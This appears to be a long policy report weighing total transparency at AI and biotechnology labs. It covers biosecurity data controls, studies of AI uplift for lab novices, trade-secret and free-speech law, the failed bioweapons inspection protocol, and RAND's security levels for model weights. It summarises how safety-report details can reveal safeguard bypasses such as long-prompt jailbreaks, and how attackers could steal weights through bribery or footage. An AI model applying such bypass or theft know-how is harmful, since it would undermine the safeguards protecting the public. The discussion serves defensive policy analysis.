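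Microsoft scientists discovered the weakness in autumn 2023 and treated it like a software security flaw. They told a few trusted people in industry and government and helped screening companies fix their tools before announcing anything. In July 2024 they shared the problem and the fixes with an international group of DNA makers. They published a first version of the paper in December 2024 and the final version in October 2025.

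The repaired tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The proteins existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

The journal's reviewers wanted to see details the team had withheld. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on safeguards for biology, described the compromise. The team divided the sensitive material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the software that produced them. IBBIS vets anyone who asks for access. Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can challenge its reasons.

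The vetting is fairly light, so a malicious scientist with a university post might pass. A capable attacker could also rebuild the software, since its components are public. Alexanian claims only that having everything ready-made would make an attacker's work easier. Vetting also leaves a record of who asked, which an ordinary download may not. By the same reasoning, the team released more, and the final paper contains much that the first version left out.

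Bruce Wittmann said the major screening companies had patched the flaw within a week or two, but the team spent another one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Few laboratories could spend that long on every result, and a live log would leave them no time to decide.

The approach also depended on the problem being fixable. Screening companies could update their software before attackers learned of the weakness. No one can immunize the world's population in two weeks, so a short delay would have done much less to make the bird flu papers safe.

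### Levels for biological data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose restricting some data as soon as scientists produce it. They worry mainly about AI models that learn from genetic data much as chatbots learn from text. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, and the models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the proposal's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about them improved. Leaving dangerous data out of a model therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and add it back.

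The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Despite the similar name, they do not correspond to the biosafety levels of laboratories.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed and logged |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | Users with verified credentials |
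| 3 | How viruses that may infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure system |
| 4 | Changes that make possible pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure system |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their software to the data and take away only results that passed a check. This resembles the AI Futures Project's research data centres, which also let outsiders ask questions without copying everything inside. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both private and government-funded labs.

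The controls would cover only new data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that nobody can recall data already on the open web. The proposal also rests on the assumption that models need data linking genes to what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict a good deal from sequences alone, in which case the levels would need revision. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says it is still unclear how broad the restrictions should be.

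The proposal would affect a small share of biology but a larger share of virology, because level 1 covers new sequences from a very wide range of viruses. This matters during outbreaks. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers used such data to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that officials would have had to decide this before they knew how serious the outbreak was. Automatically exempting the genome of any virus newly found in sick people would remove most of this problem, and experiments on how to make the virus worse could stay restricted.

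### Whether AI can turn records into instruction

An AI model could search thousands of research logs, committee minutes and videos, collect the relevant fragments and explain them to a beginner. Details that are harmless when scattered might then become dangerous. Relman warned of a related change at the 2014 workshop, when companies were beginning to run experiments for customers by loading digital protocols into robots.

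Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no lab experience spent eight weeks using a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them the techniques. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

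This result is less reassuring than it appears. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74, which would mean that AI hurt, to 2.62.

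Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' conversations and notebooks from one of the harder tasks. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 tried a plan that could have worked. The others often didn't because the AI had given them bad advice. Of the 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. They may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. Still, poor hand skills were not the only obstacle, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes.

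AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than beginners using them.

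On one virology task, participants received the published paper describing the method, and using AI did not improve their results. The paper may have supplied what the AI would otherwise have provided. But the models did not receive the paper and had to find it themselves, so the comparison does not show how well a model would do with a laboratory's complete records.

Later assessments differ. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an analysis which concluded that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. The AI company Reflection compared its model with a rival's, Kimi K3, by asking beginners to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested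 the plans in a laboratory. An earlier study of GPT-4 also found no statistically significant gain, but small studies can easily miss a real effect.

The studies also go out of date quickly. At a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant noted that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what a determined beginner could do with late-2026 models. The trial does suggest that good written advice has not yet removed every difficulty of laboratory work.

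Open records may help trained scientists more than beginners. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). A trained scientist already has much of the tacit skill that beginners lack and may need only a sequence or a fix for one failed step, which a detailed research log could provide with or without AI.

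None of these trials tested whether a model could turn footage of a particular lab into usable instructions. The worry is plausible, since 60 per cent of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial uploaded images for the models to analyse. But people who uploaded more images did no better on the cell culture task. A lab considering a public feed could test the risk directly by giving a model its footage in a secure setting and asking experts to assess what the model had extracted from it.

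### What AI safety reports give away

AI developers face a similar problem when they describe the dangers of their models. If they report that one model is unusually good at virology or hacking, a would-be attacker learns which model to use. Withholding the test questions does not remove this attention hazard. But the public still needs to know roughly what a model can do, and an attacker could find out a good deal by trying several models.

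Information about how safeguards fail is more immediately useful. If a developer publishes the exact wording that makes a model ignore its rules, anyone can copy it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Publishing that figure alerts developers and regulators to weak safeguards without showing anyone how to get around them.

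Reports of real misuse can be selective in the same way. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) argues that the five cases Anthropic disclosed reveal gaps in AI rules, DNA screening and the oversight of risky research. Readers can draw that conclusion from a description of what the scientists were trying to do and how the company responded, without seeing the conversations themselves.

The risk of publishing also depends on timing. In 2024 Anthropic published a method of defeating safeguards with very long prompts, after briefing other developers and adding defences to its own systems. It expected others to find the method anyway, so silence would have left defenders unprepared. Likewise, if a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker should have time to fix it before a safety report describes it. If a developer has released a model's weights, however, people can keep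 using copies that later fixes won't reach, so publishing a way around that model's safeguards can do lasting harm.

A live log of safety testing would remove the delay that makes it reasonably safe to disclose test details. Anyone watching could copy a successful attack on the model while the developer's engineers were still trying to understand it. The log could instead show immediately that a test had taken place and whether the model had passed, and release the successful attack prompts only after the developer had fixed the flaw.

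### What defenders lose when labs keep secrets

People who build defences often need the same facts as attackers. DNA companies could not have repaired their screening without examples of what it missed. Alexanian said some experts had told her team never to share such information, while others had insisted that nobody could build defences without it. After the first version of the paper appeared, scientists told her that it had made the danger much more convincing than earlier papers had, because it included the kind of data those papers had left out over similar fears.

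Secrecy also hides mistakes. The biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson told the 2014 workshop that many countries under-report laboratory accidents, so other labs cannot learn from them. She said that people recognise the cause of only about a fifth of laboratory infections. A lab that claims never to have had an infection may have failed to notice, investigate or report one. Texas A&M's unreported infection shows how long such a failure can stay hidden.

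People can usually learn from lab accidents without knowing the most hazardous details. According to the National Research Council, American labs filed 1,059 reports of select agent releases between 2005 and 2012, involving 3,780 potential exposures and ten infections. Regulators could calculate an infection rate from those numbers without disclosing how to grow a pathogen.

Scientific errors are harder to expose without revealing dangerous information. If a team claims that a genetic change makes a virus spread more easily, other scientists can't check the claim without knowing which change it was. Yet a mistaken claim could misdirect vaccine makers for months. In such cases, giving vetted readers access is clearly better than complete secrecy, provided they include rivals motivated to prove the team wrong.

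Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists proposed publishing findings about AI and biology for democratic accountability, while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Laboratories could similarly tell the public what they are studying, who approved it and what has gone wrong, but show only vetted readers the sequences of enhanced viruses and notes on difficult steps. Someone outside the lab would need to check what is withheld, because a scientist who wants to hide an embarrassing failure can easily call it an information hazard.

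## Trade secrets and the loss of a technical lead

AI and biotechnology companies keep most of their secrets because competitors could use them, and those secrets would not help anyone build a weapon. American law generally treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method can qualify, as can a strain of bacteria that makes unusually large amounts of an enzyme.

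Once a trade secret is published, a court can punish whoever leaked it but can't make it secret again. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company that loses exclusive access has therefore lost its property, even if the information is still useful to it.

A patent, unlike a trade secret, requires the inventor to publish the invention in exchange for the exclusive right to it for about 20 years. A company that livestreams its work could also lose this protection. In Europe, an invention generally can't be patented if the public saw it before the inventor applied, and in the United States the inventor has only a year after disclosure to apply. A biologist with a public notebook might have to apply for a patent before writing down the result.

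### What companies would lose

| | AI developer | Biotechnology company |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy or summary | Little beyond a rough idea of what its models can do | Little beyond its general line of research |
| Dataset summary or committee minutes | Clues about where it gets its data | The organisms and genes it works on, perhaps years before a product |
| Live research log | Training methods, failed experiments and plans | Sequences, growing conditions, failed drug candidates and some patent rights |
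| Public camera feed | Whiteboards, hardware layouts and visitors | Equipment, suppliers' labels and the order of production steps |

The value of failed experiments to competitors is easy to overlook. If a company has spent $2 million on each of 30 ideas that didn't work, a competitor who reads its log can skip them and save $60 million.

Losing a trade secret hurts its owner but may help everyone else. Suppose a developer spends $50 million finding a method that cuts its computing bill by $200 million a year. If three competitors copy the method and each save as much, the total saving is $800 million a year, and customers may get lower prices. The developer loses its advantage over them but still recovers its costs.

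Compulsory openness is a bigger threat to investment in biotechnology than in AI, at least where patents don't prevent copying. A drug company may spend a decade on a treatment that a competitor could copy cheaply. If it can't keep the competitor out, it may never start, and patients won't get the drug. The public can also lose when a secret reaches a hostile government or a careless developer, even if the secret's owner loses little.

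### When publishing a secret counts as taking property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would violate this rule by publishing the health, safety and environmental data that companies had to submit to sell a pesticide. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data.

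The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether publication would be a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From October 1978, companies had legal notice that the EPA could publish much of the material, so Monsanto had no claim for anything it submitted after that. It also had no claim for data submitted before October 1972, because Congress had not yet made a specific promise about pesticide data. Between those dates, the law expressly guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data submitted then could be a taking. Even then, Monsanto could only sue for compensation and could not stop the EPA from publishing.

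Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who disagreed about the earliest data, pointed out that an agency's internal use of a secret does much less damage than publication. If the EPA used Monsanto's data to assess another American company's product, Monsanto would still have its advantage abroad, but a public livestream would destroy that advantage too.

By this reasoning, governments can require a good deal of openness if they announce it in advance, but they risk legal claims if they promise secrecy and later disclose the information. For example, California has exempted AI developers' incident reports from its public records law, so publishing reports submitted under that exemption could expose the state to claims for any trade secrets in them.

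Massachusetts lost in court even though it had announced its rule in advance. The rule required tobacco companies to report their ingredients, which the state could then make public. A federal appeals court ruled that the health benefits were speculative, while the loss of the secrets would be enormous. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court also held that the state had offered the companies no substantial benefit in return, and could not make them give up their secrets merely for permission to sell a legal product. The three judges disagreed about the reasons (Holland & Knight, 2004), but the outcome was an order blocking the rule, whereas Monsanto could have won only financial compensation.

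In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took nearly the opposite view of permission to sell. Oregon makes drug companies report costs, profits and reasons for price rises when a drug costing at least $100 a month goes up by 10 per cent or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure. The court held that access to a heavily regulated market is a real benefit, and that a company that values its secrets more can stop selling in Oregon. It added that publishing part of a large compilation might leave most of the compilation's value intact.

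The drug companies challenged the whole exception before Oregon had used it, a challenge that is much harder to win than a dispute over one published secret. They have lost very little in practice, since Oregon had not published any of the trade secrets they claimed when the court ruled. They had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and more than 10,500 in total by the end of 2023. A state that lets companies mark their own trade secrets should expect them to mark many.

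In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the drug companies' appeal, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, wrote that the court eventually hears roughly 70 to 75 per cent of cases in which it makes such a request. One question in the appeal is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). Biotechnology is highly regulated. AI developers can argue that their industry was not until very recently, so they have a better claim to protect old methods than research they begin after a disclosure law passes.

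### xAI and the right not to speak

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. When a state compels a company to say something, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The rule must then serve a compelling interest and fit it closely, and few rules pass this test. Judges are more lenient about commercial speech, such as product information for buyers. A rule on commercial speech need only directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

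California's Assembly Bill 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025, three days before it took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

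On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues because he thought xAI had not identified its trade secrets. According to PPC Land (2026), the company argued that differences between datasets matter competitively, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The day after filing its lawsuit, xAI had also published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without going to court, and a law-firm commentary on Mondaq argued that this made it harder for xAI to explain why its situation was different.

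xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal found that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced more evidence, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). California might, for instance, be demanding more detail than consumers need.

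The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Developers must comply in the meantime. xAI told the court that competitors could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The state replied that the law requires only general descriptions. The words "high-level summary" support the state's reading, but the law's list of topics is open-ended, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would stop.

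xAI's fear looks exaggerated for the summaries that companies have actually posted. OpenAI's lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, which no competitor would find surprising. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law on the ground that large companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work. Such vague summaries do little to change that.

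### What a livestreaming mandate would face

No court has ruled on a public livestream from a research lab. Existing cases suggest that a compulsory livestream would be hard to defend in court, and that a requirement to give written records to a regulator would be much easier to defend.

Bernal treated California's summaries as commercial speech because buyers could use them. A livestream would mostly show research that nobody can buy yet, and much of it would never lead to a product. A company could argue that the feed gives consumers no information about what is on sale, so strict scrutiny should apply. The state would answer that it was preventing catastrophes, which is a compelling interest. It would then have to explain why inspectors, or a log published after a delay, would not be enough.

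Judges also distinguish between making a company address the public and making it file a report that the government publishes. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly treated filing a report as the narrower method. A law requiring a developer to broadcast its work would be easier to challenge in court than one requiring it to send logs to an agency, which could release suitable parts.

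Whether a government can require a disclosure also depends on its content. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, would have let Oregon collect prices and sales figures but not make companies explain their pricing strategy. In another California case, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A list of training runs is closer to a sales figure than to an opinion. A safety case is an argument, so it might be harder to require, even though it gives away fewer secrets.

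Under takings law, the government might have to compensate companies for trade secrets exposed by a livestream. The Ninth Circuit thought Oregon could publish a harmless part of a secret, but nobody can select what to release in an unedited live feed. If Congress required such a feed, the *Monsanto* ruling suggests that companies could not block it as a taking and would have to sue for compensation. Claims over methods developed before the law could reach billions of dollars. For later research, the government would argue that the companies knew the rules when they began.

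If the government installs the cameras, that may also count as taking physical property. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but it allowed for health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit. Cameras in licensed high-containment labs would fit that exception more easily than cameras at AI companies, which generally need no licence to train a model.

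The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski thinks courts have become too protective of corporate secrets. She reads older cases as allowing a state to make disclosure a condition of taking part in a market whenever the information helps explain the nature of a product or service. This would support much fuller reporting on models that companies sell. It offers less support for watching experiments on unreleased models, which are the ones people most worry insiders will misuse.

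Governments could avoid much of this litigation by making openness a condition of funding, as NIH does with committee minutes. A company that wants a federal grant or contract could agree to keep a public log. However, the companies with the most to hide could refuse the money, and the largest AI developers can afford to.

### Giving away a national lead

A company's loss of its technical lead matters more to outsiders if a rival state gains from it. American officials who worry about China do not much care which American company is ahead, but they would care if publication let Chinese developers catch up. A lead also gives a developer time to test its models. A developer that is eight months ahead could spend four months testing a dangerous model and still release it first, but if openness shrank its lead to two months, the same tests would put it behind.

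How much a lead shrinks depends on how long the secret would have lasted anyway. If competitors would have worked out a method within five months, publishing it on the first day shortens the leader's advantage on that method by at most five months. The loss may be smaller if competitors lack the chips to use it.

In his 2025 essay against training AGI in secret, Kokotajlo wrote that he once expected announcements of major milestones to make rivals race harder, but had come to think they would race about as hard as they could regardless. He compared secret AI projects to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposed measures far milder than a live log. Companies would publish their most important internal measurements, let employees discuss how they used new models, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers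 monitored access to those models.

A reader replied that even this would leak a great deal. Competitors could see from the measurements which line of research was working and use them to persuade investors to fund it. Outside access would make it easier to train a competing model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. The reader also doubted the comparison with the Soviet Union, since American companies don't spy on each other as a state does. A secret that Chinese intelligence has already stolen may still be worth keeping from a dozen smaller developers.

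Another participant answered that a rule for every company should not be judged by how much it would hurt one company acting alone. The participant thought the important question was whether American developers would spend more on safety if their domestic competitors were further behind. The participant added that people in the industry and their investors already tend to know roughly what is happening, while the public does not and can dismiss what it hears as hype until someone publishes credible evidence.

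The first reader accepted part of this but raised a problem that a uniform rule does not solve. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones. But companies that spend heavily on security may also spend heavily on safety, so a disclosure rule could take the most from the developers who deserve the advantage. This is the best version of the speed-up objection because it does not depend on whether China steals everything. It is a reason to publish what a model can do and how it behaved in tests, but not how the company built it.

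That compromise would still reveal useful information. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It did not publish its training method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and published an account of how it trained the model. DeepSeek may have been working on similar ideas already, but it knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach could succeed.

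Rivals also get secrets by simpler means. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 for allegedly taking trade secrets. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, requires no insider. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

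These cases weaken the claim that secrecy preserves a long lead, and investigators hear only about the thieves who are caught. Publication would still help competitors, though. A thief has to find the right files, understand them and avoid arrest, while a reader of a public log gets the same material at once, with explanations. Covert projects and small developers without a spy service would gain the most. The log could give them a method they would otherwise lack, whereas a large Chinese company might only get it a few months early.

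The objection is therefore strong when applied to publishing training methods live, but weak when applied to publishing test results, incidents or the existence of a large training run. It also weakens as the information ages. A two-year-old training log would help a leading competitor very little, but investigators could still use it to show that an executive had tampered with a model.

### The inspectors who never came

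Governments have accepted the trade-secret objection before, at the end of a long negotiation over biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or holding these weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995, negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories and to let an international team visit some of them.

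American drug companies already had experience of such visits. Under a 1992 agreement meant to settle doubts about Russia's weapons programme, American and British officials visited Russian sites, and Russian officials could visit Western ones in return. In 1994 the Russians visited Pfizer's research centre in Groton, Connecticut, and its plant near Terre Haute, Indiana, which the US Army had built to produce biological weapons in the Second World War. Pfizer had bought the plant after its weapons role ended, but still had to open working buildings to a foreign government's experts. The visits left the company unhappy and hardened the industry's opposition to routine inspections.

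The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, a trade association, said it supported the ban on biological weapons. It could accept an investigation of a specific, serious accusation, but it opposed visits to companies that nobody suspected. Its members had a particular reason to fear biological inspections. While a sample from a chemical plant reveals what the plant makes, one from a fermentation tank may contain living cells of a strain that took years to develop, and anyone who kept a few cells could grow more.

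On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft. He told the other delegations that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to catch or deter countries that wanted biological weapons. That December the United States also tried to end the group's mandate, and the negotiations never resumed.

Supporters of the protocol had good answers to concerns about business secrets. During a randomly chosen visit, the host would have decided how much access to give, so a company could have covered equipment or refused to hand over a sample. Chemical companies had been receiving international inspectors since 1997 under the treaty banning chemical weapons. Drug factories also let in inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, who see far more than the protocol's visitors would have. The industry could fairly reply that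 American officials work under American law and don't go back to foreign employers.

The two American complaints were compatible, because a visit can miss a weapons programme and still reveal a company's methods. But Washington had itself pressed for narrower visits during the negotiations, partly to protect companies, before objecting that the visits were too weak to expose cheating. Each limit that protected secrets also made the inspections less useful, and nobody found a version that satisfied both the companies and the people worried about cheating.

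Business secrets may not have been the only reason for keeping inspectors out. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but inspectors would still have asked about it, which gave the government a motive of its own.

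The episode is better evidence of the opponents' political strength than of commercial damage. There appears to be no public record of Pfizer losing a secret through the Russian visits. Yet companies and the government blocked short visits by a few trained inspectors who would have been bound to secrecy. A live feed open to the whole world would require much more disclosure than those visits.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 its members set up a working group on topics including compliance and verification, but it missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The next review conference is due by 2027. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone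 could trust. Any such system would need data from laboratories and drug factories, whose owners still have trade secrets to protect, as they did in 2001.

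## Theft, sabotage and the safety of equipment and staff

Opponents of livestreaming fear that public footage would show thieves and saboteurs where a company keeps its model, who has access to it and when the building is quiet. Thieves and saboteurs care more about these details than about how the company trained the model, which is what competitors want to know.

### What an attacker has to find out

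To steal model weights, an attacker has to find a machine that holds them, gain access to it, and copy out terabytes of data before anyone stops the transfer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, identifies about 38 ways of getting at the weights, from hacking to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that a weakness to just one of them is usually enough for an attacker to succeed. It cites a 2007 news report about masked thieves who raided a Chicago data centre that had been raided before.

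A thief who wants a pathogen has to know which freezer holds it, how to get in and out, and how to keep the sample alive. Insiders already know most of this. Damaging a building takes less information than stealing from it, especially if the building is a large data centre, where power lines and cooling equipment are often outdoors.

| Detail | Where it could appear | Use to an attacker | How soon the lab could change it |
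|---|---|---|---|
| Building layout | Mainly footage | Saves visits to scout the site | Years |
| Routines of staff and guards | Continuous footage; times in logs | Shows when few people are around | Days |
| Types of equipment | Footage and research logs | Points to known weaknesses | Months or years |
| Screens, labels and passwords | Footage | May give access directly | Minutes, if the lab notices |
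| Names and faces | Minutes, logs and footage | Identifies people to bribe, threaten or impersonate | Never |

Published photographs can show everything in the table except routines, which people can learn only by watching for days or weeks. A livestream would let them do this remotely.

Staff names may be more useful to an attacker than floor plans. The experts RAND consulted gave a major criminal group a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding against a typical organisation through bribery or extortion, and an amateur no more than 20 per cent. These are rough averages, but a feed showing who opens which door would probably help a well-funded attacker choose whom to bribe or extort.

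### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks a developer's security by the most capable attackers it could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, basic encryption and staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres; weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
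| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; background checks |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; armed guards; nobody works alone |

At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month, including data on paper and disks. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves. Staff regularly inspect the equipment for drill holes, hidden devices and swapped cables. The developer maintains eight independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection, such as bodyguards.

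The levels are informed judgements that nobody has fully tested. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart, in *Security* (May 2025), estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. Thiergart co-leads a task force that is preparing the industry for SL5 with help from security staff at several AI developers. The task force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They would need new buildings, which take years to plan, and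 better chips, because current AI chips are not designed to resist physical attack. No developer appears to have reached SL5 by the end of 2026.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not make companies secure enough. This is a reason to require companies to disclose their security level. California's SB 53 makes them describe how they protect unreleased weights, but does not require them to disclose that level. Disclosure would help criminals pick the least secure company, but the attackers most likely to succeed are states, which have the resources to try every company.

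### Openness at the higher levels

RAND's security levels allow cameras, and SL2 calls for them in offices. The conflict begins when outsiders can watch the footage, and it becomes acute at SL4. At that level, machines that hold weights must not be visible through a window, phones and other digital devices are banned nearby, and the developer treats details of its security system as sensitive. A public feed from a room containing these machines would defeat most of these precautions. A lobby feed would leave them intact but reveal very little about misuse.

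Safety policies, test results and incident reports can be published at every security level, since they are short and staff can check them before release. A research log is harder to accommodate at SL5. The monthly limit of 50 gigabytes is enough for about 50,000 long novels, but RAND expects transfers out of the isolated network to be rare, which rules out a live log of anything done there. A developer could still publish the log in monthly batches. The AI Futures Project's outgoing link would not meet the SL5 standard, because it could send a month's allowance of data in about 14 hours.

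RAND's original levels protect weights, and a developer can guard its weights closely without hiding its methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), sets out five separate levels for methods and suggests that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. Total research transparency goes much further and publishes nearly all the methods. Its supporters can therefore fairly say that publishing an algorithm does not give anyone access to the machine that holds the weights.

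The task force's draft would make live publication impossible, even of material that would not help anyone steal weights. It counts research and software among the assets to protect, and puts model development on a network with no outside connection. A government that wanted both SL5 and open research would have to adopt RAND's narrower version, which isolates the weights and the work that needs direct access to them.

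### What photographs of Natanz revealed

On April 8, 2008, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, toured the Natanz plant, which enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. Iran released 48 photographs of the visit. *Iran Nuclear Program* (2008), a post about the pictures on the blog Uskowi on Iran, quoted an arms control analyst who had told The New York Times, "This is intel to die for."

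Some of the pictures showed Ahmadinejad holding part of a new centrifuge. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, used his height to estimate the part's length. A news report had given his height as 163 centimetres, and the part looked about a third as long, or 54 centimetres, which was close to another specialist's earlier estimate of 50 centimetres. More pictures help with such work, and a later post on the blog describes measuring a centrifuge in as many images as the analyst could find and averaging the results. A livestream would supply far more images than Iran did.

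The most revealing of the presidential photographs showed a control-room display. Iran connected 164 centrifuges in groups called stages, but had not disclosed how many were in each. A Princeton physicist had estimated these numbers after an Iranian official let slip that there were fifteen stages. Langner, a security firm that specialises in industrial equipment, then examined the display in the photograph. Rows of green dots represented working centrifuges, and faint grey columns beneath them marked the stages. Langner counted the dots above each visible column and got 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 20 centrifuges.

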